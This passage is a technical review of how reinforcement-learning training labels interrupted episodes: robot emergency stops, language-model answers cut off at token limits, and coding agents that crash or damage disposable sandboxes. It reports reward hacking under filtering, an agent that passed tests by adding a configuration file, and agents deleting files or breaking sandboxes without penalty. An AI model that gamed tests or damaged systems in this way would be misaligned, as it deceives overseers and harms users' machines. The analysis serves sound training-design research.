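They demonstrated this in Lunar Lander by setting the penalty for a stop to zero. Stops still ended the episode, and the learner still treated them as terminations. Because the new reward gave it nothing to gain or lose, the policy should have settled on the prior policy. Instead it learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Their standard training run for this task lasts 2.5 million steps, with the policy frozen for the first 200,000 while the critic learns. They had chosen that freeze by running the method with zero reward and checking that performance held steady, so the method doesn't normally collapse when there is nothing to learn.

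The result is striking, but their explanation is incomplete. As written, the objective only subtracts 1 for a stop and ω times the divergence from the prior. With the stop penalty at zero, the prior policy scores zero, the highest possible score, whether or not the episode ends early, so stopping forfeits no later reward. For termination to lower the score, the program must have given ordinary steps a value above zero.

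One likely cause is the bonus for random choices in soft actor-critic, the algorithm they used. Their theorem requires the weight on this bonus to equal ω, so that the bonus and the charge cancel exactly when the policy matches the prior, but the published settings adjust the weight automatically. Any positive remainder at each step acts as a small survival bonus, which a stop cuts off.

A positive constant in the reward would have the same effect, as in imitation learning. In their proofs, Luo and colleagues replace the rewards of 0 and −1 with 1 and 0, and note that the shift doesn't change the result. That is true if the episode carries on after an intervention. These are the values at γ = 0.99 for a robot that will never trigger another stop:

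| Reward on an ordinary step / at a stop | No stop | Stop as termination | Stop as truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 / 0 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

With truncation, a stop lowers the estimated value by 1 in both rows. With termination, it lowers the value by 1 in the first row and by 100 in the second. The zero-penalty test is therefore good evidence that the termination label can act as a penalty by itself, much like the hidden collision penalty for racing cars. The test doesn't show how large that penalty is in general, or that termination is always a penalty. If the robot can expect many more stops, its future value under the 0 and −1 rewards is negative, and termination becomes a bonus.

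### A wreck for the price of a stop

Truncation has the opposite weakness. Suppose the machine earns a reward of 1 per step, and the shortcut gives a reward of 4 but would wreck the machine. A supervisor presses the stop button every time, just before the machine breaks. The agent keeps the 4 and receives a penalty of 1 for the stop. The critic assigns the halted machine a value of 100 because it still works.

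The target for the shortcut is 4 − 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 102 with truncation and 4 − 1 = 3 with termination. The safe action is worth 100, so under truncation the agent learns to take the shortcut, and it will wreck the machine once the supervisor is not there to stop it. Any penalty above 3 would deter it here, but the penalty would have to be 99 to match the value lost in a wreck.

Treating an emergency stop as termination assumes that the catastrophe would have happened and that nothing of value would have followed, while treating it as truncation assumes that the robot would have gone back to work from where it stood. Which assumption is right depends on why the supervisor pressed the button. Termination is closer to the truth for the robot about to hit a wall, and truncation is closer for the robot that took a harmless wrong turn. Truncation also suits the stuck robot, provided the critic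 has learned that a stuck robot earns little reward.

A single stop button doesn't record why it was pressed, so a designer who gives every stop the same label will assign the wrong value to some of them. Two buttons, one for danger and one for everything else, would help. A supervisor could also estimate the probability q that the harm would have followed, and the target would become −1 + γ(1 − q)V(s′). This again uses a continuation factor, but one set by a judgement about the world rather than by what makes training work.

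The critic's estimate for the halted state is also weak evidence. If the supervisor always stops the robot one step from the wall, the halted state is another final state with no recorded step out of it.

False alarms widen the gap in the data because each one hides the rest of an episode. In Lunar Lander, the method with the prior still landed 91% of the time when 90% of full-length flights would have had a false alarm, but only 61% of the time when 99% would have had one. Missed stops hurt performance much less. When the simulated supervisor overlooked 99% of the steps that called for a stop, the craft still landed in 95% of tests, compared with 20% for RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues explain that a missed stop only weakens the average penalty. That holds in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, but on a real robot a missed stop may result in a damaging crash.

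All of these success rates come from tests without a supervisor, which is the right way to find out whether a policy depends on being rescued. However, they measure how often the craft lands, and a 99% landing rate would be poor for a craft carrying people because one attempt in a hundred would fail.

### Recordings that continue after the rescue

The choice of label matters less if recording continues after the supervisor takes over. In Luo and colleagues' method, the supervisor can steer for a few steps and then hand back control, several times in one episode if necessary. The step before each takeover gets the −1, and all steps, including the supervisor's, go into the training data. The critic can therefore learn what follows a takeover, but it learns the value of a rescued robot because the crash is still missing from the data.

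The method depends on the supervisor taking over at the right moments. In a simulated walking task, the expert scored about 20 on a scale where a good policy scores 100. The robot reached 103 when takeovers followed its bad actions, but only 19 when they came at random. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate. The robot can easily retry a badly placed peg, so a penalty of one point per takeover does no harm in that task.

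*SafeExplorer* replaces the person with a recovery controller, which takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a region the designer considers safe. If the robot returns to that region, the critic's target is the value after recovery, discounted for the time the recovery took, as for the racing car that reverses out of its crashes. If the robot falls, the target is only the reward for falling, discounted for the time the fall took. For example, if the value after recovery is 100, a 20-step recovery gives a target of 82, while a fall with zero reward gives a target of 0.

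In the simulated Ant task, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. If successful recoveries took 20 steps, the average value at a takeover would be about 75. A learner would set this value to 0 if it treated every takeover as a termination, and to 100 if it treated every takeover as a truncation.

These targets are exact only if the robot and the controller behave the same way every time. Otherwise, each recording is one sample of the possible outcomes. If a recording ends during a recovery, the program takes an optimistic shortcut by provisionally counting the recovery as a success and using the critic's estimate.

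The evidence for this way of computing values is mixed. On HalfCheetah, it raised the average reward from 1,982 to 3,870 over five runs, but ten runs with the same settings averaged only 2,608. When the experimenters switched off the recovery controller for testing, the gain could not be distinguished from noise on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on the four-legged Go1 it was larger than the gain from any other component. On Ant, most of the improvement came from another part of the method, which trains the policy to imitate the controller's actions only in successful recoveries.

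The complete method had 866 falls during training on Ant, compared with 37,600 for standard PPO. *SafeExplorer* states that these values and fall counts assume the controller stays on the robot after training. If falls during the controller's own training are counted towards a single run, the reduction on Ant shrinks from 43-fold to twofold. In trials with weak controllers on Walker2D, the robot fell about three times as often as with standard PPO.

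## Language-model answers cut off at a token limit

When a language model's answer is cut off during training, it has usually reached a maximum length. Unlike a supervisor's emergency stop, this cutoff doesn't depend on whether something looks wrong. The model may be one line from the solution or stuck repeating the same paragraph. In both cases there is no final answer to grade, so training has to rely on an assumption about what the finished answer would have been worth.

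### One reward at the end

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the question plus all the tokens so far, each action is the next token, and an episode is one answer. In mathematics and programming, the only reward comes after the last token, when a program grades the finished answer, often giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Designers usually set the discount factor γ to 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 1,000 tokens would shrink to 0.00004 of its size, and many answers run to tens of thousands of tokens. With no discount and a reward of 0 or 1, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

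Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer did better than expected, and less likely if it did worse. This difference is called the advantage. In PPO, the algorithm that trained several of the simulated robots, a critic predicts the final reward from each point in the answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and the advantage of each one is

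(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

### Four ways to treat an unfinished answer

The designer can score a cut-off answer as a failure, leave it out of training (filtering), add a penalty that grows as answers approach the limit, or estimate the reward the answer would have received if it had been completed.

Under GRPO, filtering comes in two versions, because an answer left out of the policy update can still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are correct, 4 are wrong and 8 hit the limit. These are the advantages:

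| Treatment of cut-off answers | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Left out of the update only | +1.73 | −0.58 | None |
| Left out of the update and the group statistics | +1.00 | −1.00 | None |

In the bottom row, the advantages of the finished answers sum to zero. The update favours correct answers over wrong ones but does not favour finishing. In the middle row, the advantages sum to 4.6, so finished answers gain probability overall.

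*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made filtering popular. Its baseline gave every cut-off answer a negative reward, which can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, averaging scores over 32 attempts per problem. Plain GRPO scored 30%, and filtering raised this to 36%.

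The researchers also proposed a soft penalty for long answers, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls steadily to −1 at 20,480, where generation stops. The program adds it to a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one that just fits within the limit scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The soft penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%, but the researchers added their techniques one after another, so the gain might differ in another order.

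### Does filtering help?

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared both versions of filtering with none at all. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K), which roughly 40% of answers hit at first. If cut-off answers score 0, the average reward is

share of answers that finish × accuracy among finished answers

If 60% of answers finish within the token limit, half of those are correct, and unfinished answers score zero, the average score is 30%. Training can raise it to 36% either by getting 72% of answers to finish or by getting 60% of the finished ones right.

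Without filtering, nearly all the early improvement came from the model finishing more of its answers. The share of answers cut off fell sharply over the first 100 steps, while accuracy among finished answers dropped and only later began to recover. Part of that drop may just reflect the model finishing more of the harder questions, which tend to need longer answers.

Leaving cut-off answers out of both the update and the group statistics had the opposite effect. Accuracy among finished answers rose, but the share of answers cut off climbed steadily and overall accuracy fell. He et al. call this apparent reward hacking. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update but keeping them in the group statistics gave results in between.

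The three models were equally accurate when tested with a 32K limit, so the researchers scored cut-off answers as failures in their final recipe. The 8K stage of that recipe shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. The shorter answers did no lasting harm, because length and accuracy both increased once the researchers raised the limit.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found that the answer depends on the limit. They trained another 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage they ran training with and without filtering from the same starting point. At 8K, where about 30% of answers were initially too long, filtering clearly helped. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K it lowered the scores:

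| Test | Limit in the test | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 32K | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 32K | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32K | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 32K | 45.1 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 64K | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 64K | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 64K | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64K | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences in mathematics are small. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 is barely larger than the noise from sampling answers, and a second training run could differ by more. The best evidence that filtering does harm comes from the programming test LiveCodeBench v6. Liu and colleagues attribute the lead of training without filtering to its shorter answers, which fit the limit more often. That explains why the lead in mathematics shrinks when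 the test allows 64K tokens, but not why the lead on LiveCodeBench v6 stays at about 3 points.

The two teams disagree about the 8K stage, where the Skywork runs showed no benefit from filtering. The teams started from different models and used different data, and neither comparison shows which difference mattered.

A length penalty isn't a safe substitute for filtering either. In *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025), neither method improved the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering led to the longest answers, probably because it left cut-off answers unpenalized, and the soft length penalty led to the shortest, which limited exploration.

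### Reward among the answers that finish

The rising cut-off share in the Skywork runs has a mathematical explanation, which *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) derives for training with a critic. The derivation treats a whole answer as one action and assumes that the critic is accurate.

Take one question. Let p(a) be the probability that the model writes answer a, R(a) the reward for that answer, and P the probability of finishing. The mean reward among finished answers is

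M = Σ p(a)R(a) / P

where the sum covers finished answers only. A critic that trains only on finished answers learns to predict M. Now let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction and rate of change as the model's parameters change. By the quotient rule,

∇M = [Σ R(a)∇p(a) − M∇P] / P

P is the sum of p(a) over the same answers, so ∇P = Σ ∇p(a), and the two terms combine:

∇M = Σ (R(a) − M)∇p(a) / P

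Since ∇p(a) equals p(a)∇log p(a), the right-hand side is the average of (R(a) − M)∇log p(a) over finished answers. The program applies this same update when it filters cut-off answers from both the policy and the critic. Training therefore maximises M, the reward conditional on finishing, and the probability of finishing is not part of the objective.

If the program filters only the policy update, the critic still learns from every answer and predicts the overall mean V. The average update becomes

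∇M + (M − V)∇log P

When cut-off answers score worse than finished ones, V is below M and the second term pushes the model towards finishing.

Policy-only filtering puts too little pressure on the model to finish its answers. If cut-off answers earn 0, then V = PM and the second term is (1 − P)M∇log P. Training without any filtering gives M∇log P on the same scale, so when 90% of answers finish, policy-only filtering applies a tenth of the proper pressure.

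An invented example shows where each rule leads. A model can tackle a question with a quick method, which always finishes and earns 0.4 on average, or an ambitious one, which earns 0.9 if it finishes but hits the limit 90% of the time. A cut-off answer earns 0, so the ambitious method is really worth 0.09. Following the average update with an exact critic gives these end points:

| Filtering | Use of the ambitious method | Answers cut off | Reward if finished | Overall reward |
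|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Policy and critic | 100% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Policy only | 18% | 16% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Filtering out cut-off answers for both networks leads to the worst available policy, even though that policy scores best when only finished answers are counted. Filtering them out for the policy network alone avoids this but doesn't reach the best policy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that policy-only filtering biases the update, and prove that the bias disappears as cut-off answers become rare.

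The same reasoning applies to GRPO, which uses the group mean instead of a critic. Leaving cut-off answers out of the group statistics corresponds to filtering them out of the training data for both the policy and the critic, which is why the share of cut-off answers rose in the Skywork runs.

### A run in which almost nothing finished

Zhou and colleagues tested the three rules on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 200 programming problems whose solutions earn a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Each step used 512 answers, 32 for each of 16 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The critic trained alone for the first 30 steps.

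With both networks filtered, the mean reward among finished answers rose, but the share of answers cut off approached 1 and the overall reward stayed low. Plotting only the scores of finished answers would have made the model appear to keep improving.

Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy update gave the highest overall reward and fewer cut-off answers, but around step 160 the share of cut-off answers jumped and the reward dropped. In a second setting, with mathematics problems and an 8,192-token limit, filtering both networks again increased the share of cut-off answers and lowered the scores. Filtering only the policy update performed about as well as no filtering for a while and then collapsed.

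They trace the remaining instability to noise in the critic's training data. For a given question, the average squared size of the critic's update is proportional to

(prediction − mean reward)² + variance of the reward

Training can bring a critic's prediction closer to the average score for a question, but it can't remove the variation between answers. Suppose half of the answers to a question finish and earn 0.8, and the rest hit the limit and earn 0. A perfect critic predicts 0.4 and is still wrong by 0.4 on every answer. If every answer earned 0.4, the same prediction would have no error. As the critic improves, questions with varied scores therefore dominate its updates, and keeping cut-off answers in its training data can increase that variation.

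EasyPPO keeps policy-only filtering but changes how the critic trains. It divides each question's weight by the standard deviation of its rewards, which evens out the noise without changing the value the critic should learn. It also splits each batch into four and caps the size of the update from each part, so an extreme answer distorts the update for only a quarter of the data.

The main comparison covered three tasks: the programming problems, the mathematics problems, and questions that the model answers by searching in several rounds. These are the best test scores, out of 100:

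| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without filtering | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with policy-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO was the only method that never collapsed in a comparison that included two other recent variants of PPO. Most of these results come from a single run per method and task. On the programming problems, the researchers ran the comparison three times, and training collapsed in two of the three runs with policy-only filtering and in none with EasyPPO.

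The evidence for the new critic training is stronger than the evidence for filtering. Filtering only the policy update, without the new critic training, lowered the best AIME score by more than 3 points. Filtering may be unnecessary once the critic is stable, but every test of the new critic training also filtered the policy update.

### A limit on the task or on the training budget

If users will get their answers under the same limit, an answer that runs out of tokens is useless to them and should score 0. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines the task this way, with a reward of 1 only for an answer that is correct and within the limit. The model then needs to know how many tokens it has left, just as a robot facing a real deadline needs to know how much time is left. It can work this out because its state includes every token it has written, but it has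 to learn the limit from experience.

When a training schedule starts with an 8K token limit and later raises it to 32K, the early limit is set by the training budget. A correct solution that needs 9,000 tokens scores 0 in the first stage and 1 in the next. Treating the 8K cutoff as a failure is the same mistake as recording a fall when a robot's episode reaches its time limit.

The size of this mistake depends on what the model would have written next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained 8-billion-parameter models with several token limits and examined the answers that exceeded them. At 8K, many of these answers contained extended reasoning. At 20K, more of them were repetitive or showed no sign of ending, and filtering them out brought little benefit. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which most of a 1.5-billion-parameter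 model's answers that exceeded 32K tokens also exceeded 64K.

This fits the pattern in AceReason-Nemotron. At a short token limit, many cut-off answers would have scored above 0 if finished, so filtering them out removes an error. Most answers cut off at a long limit would have scored close to 0, and filtering them out removes a justified penalty.

A model stuck in a loop has in effect entered an absorbing state, since more tokens only bring more repetition. Filtering out cut-off answers would then hide a real failure. The runs in *Part I* are a partial counterexample, because filtering reduced the proportion of cut-off answers that repeated endlessly. *Part I* suggests that penalising unfinished answers had made the model worse at determining when to stop.

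Scoring a cut-off answer 0 can be useful in training even when the score is mistaken. *PAEC* (2026) notes that a token limit discourages very long answers without an explicit length penalty. In its training, about a tenth of answers hit the limit at the start, and the share soon fell to a low level. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) deliberately cuts answers off, but only on questions the model already solves reliably. It shortens unusually long answers and grades the remaining text, which penalizes padding without penalizing difficult reasoning.

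### Estimating the missing reward

The robot experiments suggest bootstrapping at the cutoff when the limit comes from the budget rather than the task. However, language models lack several of the conditions that made this work for robots.

A walking robot receives reward on every step, so it has already collected most of its return when time runs out. A language model has received no reward when it reaches the token limit, so the critic's estimate would be the entire return. That return is also undiscounted, so an error of 1 in the estimate changes the value of the first token by 1. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 at step 300 would change the value of the first step by only 0.05.

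The critic also lacks training data on what follows a cut-off answer. A walking robot stopped at a time limit has usually been in similar states earlier in an episode, but an answer's length is part of its state, and no answer continues past the 32,768-token limit.

Suppose that, with 1,000 tokens left, 5% of answers will finish in time and 80% of those will be correct. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.8. One trained on all answers, with cut-offs scored as 0, predicts 0.04. If half of these answers would have been correct given unlimited tokens, the value needed for bootstrapping is 0.5, which neither critic could learn from its training data. To estimate it, the designer would have to let some answers run past the limit, much as Kernbach and colleagues let their simulator run on.

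Bootstrapping at a final limit would also reward a model for not finishing. If promising but unfinished answers were valued at 0.6 and finished ones received an average reward of 0.5, the model would score higher by writing until the limit. The checking program would never grade those unfinished answers, so nothing would correct the estimate, just as nothing corrects it when the wrecked machine is labelled as a truncation.

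*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the critic's value estimate when an answer is temporarily cut off. Each round of training pauses unfinished answers after 8K new tokens, updates the policy on those tokens, and resumes the answers in the next round, up to a total of 24K. At the pause, the calculation treats the estimated value as unchanged after one more token. The critic trains only on finished answers, using their actual rewards. The method can also skip the newest tokens, whose advantage estimates are the least reliable. *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023) had already proposed discarding estimates near a cut because they are the most biased.

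The method scored 62 on AIME 2024 and matched PPO with 20K-token answers in 60% less time. But it depends heavily on the critic. With the settings used, the weight given to later changes in the critic's estimate falls by 5% per token, to under 1% after a hundred tokens. If the model misreads a condition at token 2,000 and fails at token 20,000, the update discourages the misreading only if the critic's estimate drops within about a hundred tokens of it. The critic can learn to recognise such errors because the answer resumes after the pause and eventually receives a grade.

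## Coding agents that break a disposable sandbox

A coding agent is a language model that works on a computer by typing commands and reading the output. It can delete files, stop programs and use up memory, so it can do permanent damage, unlike a model that only writes out an answer to a mathematics problem. During training it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the training software creates for one episode and then deletes. This protects real machines, but the agent never has to work in an environment it damaged in an earlier episode.

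### From a fresh container to a test result

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes for training coding agents at Amazon. In two weeks, the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. Each task consists of a bug report or similar request, a copy of a software repository from before the fix, a set of tests, and an image, which is a snapshot of a file system with the necessary programs installed.

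The service starts a fresh container from the image, and the agent runs commands and edits files in it over many turns. When the agent stops, the training program saves the differences between the repository and its original version as a patch. It then starts a second container from the same image, applies the patch and runs the tests. The result becomes the reward, and the program deletes both containers. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang et al., 2026) also tests the patch on a clean copy of the repository, and gives a reward of 1 only if the patch fixes the bug without breaking features that already worked.

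In the earlier example of the wrecked machine, termination gave wrecking the machine a low value because a working machine would have kept receiving reward. Here the episode ends when the agent submits its patch, and no reward follows even if the sandbox is intact. Damage lowers the reward only if it keeps the agent from producing a good patch.

Suppose an agent runs out of disk space while installing a package. It deletes a folder of backups, finishes the installation and fixes the bug. The patch contains only the code change, the tests pass, and the reward is 1. An agent that looks for something harmless to delete also gets 1, or less if the search uses up its remaining turns.

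The reward can fail to reflect damage for several reasons. The patch omits everything outside the repository, and the second container, where the tests run, has fresh copies of whatever the agent deleted or misconfigured there. The tests check only part of what the patch changes. If the sandbox crashes, the training program may discard the episode. The next episode starts in a new container, so the damage doesn't make later tasks harder.

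These consequences follow from the design and don't depend on any measurement. The design is meant to stop agents from bypassing the tests. An earlier agent at Amazon did this by adding a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically, so the program now leaves such files out of the patch. Grading in a clean container prevents many similar tricks, but it also means that changes to the agent's own sandbox can't affect the score.

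Deleting a container undoes only what happened inside it. SWE-Master's containers keep their network access so that agents can install packages, and deleting the container doesn't remove a file the agent uploaded during an episode. The agent's patch doesn't show what it sent over the network either. Yan and colleagues now block outgoing connections from their coding sandboxes, but in one check, all six sandboxes labelled as cut off from the internet could reach it.

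### Tests on the state the agent leaves behind

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Amazon, describes a coding stage in which the program copies the tests into the agent's own sandbox after the agent has finished and runs them there. An agent that has deleted the Python interpreter therefore fails any test that needs it, whereas patch-only grading would have supplied a new interpreter. Deleting the backups still carries no penalty unless a test checks for them.

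AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, tests the final state of a whole simulated world with nine applications and about 100 users. The agent completes tasks by writing Python programs that operate the applications. A test that reads the final state can also check that nothing else has changed, for example that an agent asked to delete one message left the others alone. Patch-only grading cannot check this, because the second container never held the agent's changes outside the patch.

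The deterrent effect of a test for unwanted changes depends on how the reward combines test results. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld in *Explore More, Drift Less*, using two reward rules. The first gives 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and the second gives the fraction of tests passed. Suppose nine tests cover the requested work and a tenth checks for unwanted changes. An agent that does the work but also deletes somebody's photographs gets 0 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second.

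The model completed 79.5% of the test tasks after training with the first rule and 77.7% with the second, a difference that Pu and colleagues call suggestive at most. A designer could therefore choose between the rules on other grounds, such as the much greater weight that the first gives to a single test for harm.

Software can also compare a machine before and after use. Yan and colleagues sometimes reuse their test containers to save time. Their program records a baseline that includes the repository, installed packages, system and home folders, and running processes. After each use, it restores this state or deletes the container. The check typically takes a quarter to half a second. The same comparison could run on the agent's own sandbox, but the designer would have to decide which changes count as damage, since installing a package is often part of the task.

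### Deciding who caused a crash

A damaged sandbox may stop working before there is anything to grade. The training program then needs a rule for whether the crash counts against the agent. Pu and colleagues give their rule in appendix G of their paper.

An episode scores 0, like any wrong answer, if the agent caused the crash, for example by writing an infinite loop, using up its memory allowance or corrupting the state of its episode. If the infrastructure caused the crash, the program removes the episode from training. This happens, for example, when a server process dies or when the operating system kills it because another episode on the same machine took too much memory.

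Training uses GRPO with 32 episodes per task. Episodes are removed before scoring, so they don't affect their group's mean or standard deviation. Pu and colleagues chose this order because scoring a server crash as 0 would distort the comparison between the remaining episodes. But when the agent could have avoided the crash, this filtering makes training maximise reward among completed episodes only, as happens when answers cut off at a token limit are filtered out.

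It is hard to tell whether the agent or the server caused a crash. The server software uses a rule of thumb, and Pu and colleagues know of no exact method for an agent that runs arbitrary code among the environment's own processes. The agent gets a 0 it doesn't deserve if the software attributes a server fault to it. If the software instead attributes the agent's fault to the server, the episode is lost, which Pu and colleagues acknowledge biases training in the optimistic direction.

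Corruption that spreads from one episode to others counts as an infrastructure fault. Removing the affected episodes is fair, but the published rule doesn't specify how to score the episode that caused the corruption. If the program removes that episode too, an agent that corrupts several episodes avoids the 0 it would get for corrupting only its own.

Nobody knows how much removing episodes mattered in this experiment, because the removed episodes weren't counted. The main run had 259,200 episodes, so removing 1% would mean losing about 2,600. The model also wasn't retrained with every removed episode scored as a failure, a test that would put an upper limit on the effect, according to the paper. According to the logs, text generation never aborted, but that doesn't rule out crashes in the environment.

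Pu and colleagues used a harsher rule for repairing real software projects. A correct patch earned 1, a wrong patch earned 0, and an episode earned −0.2 if it ended in a crash, a timeout, no patch or a patch that couldn't be applied. They wanted to separate attempts that left nothing to test from wrong patches, so the −0.2 isn't an estimate of damage.

The crash penalty's effect depends on the other episodes in the group. Suppose rewards were standardised as on AppWorld, with 16 episodes per task. If 15 patches are wrong and one episode crashes, the crash gets an advantage of −3.87 and each wrong patch gets +0.26. A penalty of any size would give these figures, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. If eight patches are correct, seven are wrong and one episode crashes, the crash gets −1.34 and each wrong patch gets −0.95. Training therefore discourages crashes strongly on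 tasks the agent can't solve, but on tasks it solves half the time, a crash is only somewhat worse than a wrong patch.

### The same hang under different rules

When an agent runs a command that never finishes, the sandbox hangs until time runs out. The software-repair setup of Pu and colleagues gives such an episode a reward of −0.2. Other training programs give it a partial reward or leave it out of training.

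SWE-Master submits whatever patch exists when the agent reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens, and gives half the normal reward if the patch passes. Early in training, about 20% of episodes hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising its own tests. Song and colleagues found that 24.3% of these episodes had already solved the problem. Scoring every episode that hit a limit as a failure had caused training to collapse.

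The training of *DeepSWE-Preview*, Agentica's 2025 coding agent, left out any episode that ran longer than 20 minutes or reached the limit on steps or context length, so a hung sandbox had no direct effect on what the agent learned. But a patch that made the tests run for more than five minutes scored 0. The same infinite loop could therefore cause an episode to be left out of training if the agent ran it, or to score 0 if the agent left it in the patch.

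Rufus-Air treats a test that runs too long in the opposite way. It labels an episode as aborted if the sandbox doesn't start, the connection drops or the tests time out, and removes the episode before computing advantages. Chang and colleagues describe these failures as unrelated to the agent's behaviour. That is safe to assume when a sandbox doesn't start, but the agent could cause a timeout by leaving behind a background process that slows the tests, which run in the same sandbox.

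SWE-Master's rule for container failures is broader than its justification. Song and colleagues explain that containers sometimes fail to start because of faulty hardware or storage. The agent can't be responsible for such a failure, because it hasn't run any commands yet. But the rule also covers "environment crashes", and a crash after the agent has run dozens of commands may well be its fault.

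Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train agents for general computer work in *ClawGym II*. Their program discards episodes in which the sandbox returns an HTTP error or fails to initialise. It also discards episodes in which the record of the model's calls splits into too many branches, which is usually a failure of the model rather than the sandbox: the model has been repeating itself or failing to produce valid output.

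Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit argument for removal in *AgentCPM-Explore*, which describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to do research on the web. They drop an episode when the cause of its failure is hard to establish, a principle they call "filtering over attribution". If a tool responds too slowly or returns a server error, they remove the failed episode or give it a neutral reward. They also remove failures caused by badly formatted output and failed episodes with too many turns.

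The rule for environmental faults excludes only failed episodes, which biases the measured success rate upward even when the agent didn't cause the faults. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its episodes when the tools work and in a quarter when they don't, and the tools fail in 20 of 100 episodes. The agent then succeeds in 40 + 5 = 45 episodes. Removing the 15 failures that the tools may have caused leaves 45 successes in 85 episodes, or 53%, which is higher than the agent's 50% success rate with working tools.

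| System | Episode reaches a limit | Sandbox or tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | 0 if the agent wrote an infinite loop | Removed if the server software attributes the fault to itself, otherwise 0 |
| Pu and colleagues, software repair | −0.2 for a timeout | −0.2 for a crash |
| SWE-Master | Half reward if the patch passes | Removed |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Removed | No rule given |
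| Rufus-Air | Removed if the tests time out | Removed |
| ClawGym II | Stopped at the time limit | Removed |
| AgentCPM-Explore | Removed if it failed after too many turns | Removed or neutral if it failed |

### Why designers remove broken episodes

Sandbox faults can disrupt training. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an earlier coding model whose training kept crashing or improved only slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. An audit of a sample of early episodes then found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

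Some of these faults gave the agent false information or false rewards. One error left the agent with empty output for about 40 steps in the worst cases. Wrong system settings corrupted the test results in 6% to 7% of samples, and overloaded disks caused timeouts in a similar share of episodes. After the team repaired the sandbox service, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

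Pu and colleagues saw a similar effect. Before they stabilised their servers, training levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed, and comparable methods later reached 73% to 74%. The new server software both prevented faults and removed affected episodes, so they can't say how much each contributed. The KwaiKAT gains came from repairs, so neither result isolates the benefit of filtering. *AgentCPM-Explore* reports that removing the format filter or the length filter made training worse, but its ablations don't include the filter for environmental faults.

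If the program scores random server faults as failures, they add noise and also bias training towards agents that use fewer commands. Suppose every command carries a 0.5% risk of a fault. A careful agent needs 90 commands and would solve 80% of its tasks on a perfect server, while a hasty agent needs 30 and would solve 65%. The careful agent finishes an episode without a fault 64% of the time and the hasty one 86%. Their scores are then 51% and 56%, so training favours the hasty agent. If the faulty episodes are removed, the careful agent scores higher.

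This argument holds if the fault is unrelated to the agent's commands, as when a disk is overloaded or a container never starts.

### Two policies

The ranking of policies can also be wrong in the other direction when the agent causes the faults. In an invented example, policy A solves 60% of its tasks and never breaks the sandbox. Policy B takes risks, perhaps by overwriting system packages without checking what depends on them. It breaks the sandbox in 30% of its episodes and solves 70% of the rest, so its true success rate is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If the broken episodes are discarded, B scores 70% and ranks above A.

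| Treatment of broken episodes | Average reward for A | Average reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Scored 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Scored −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

B appears to be the better policy by ten percentage points when the broken episodes are removed. The ranking would be the same if B broke the sandbox 90% of the time, because only its success rate in the remaining episodes counts.

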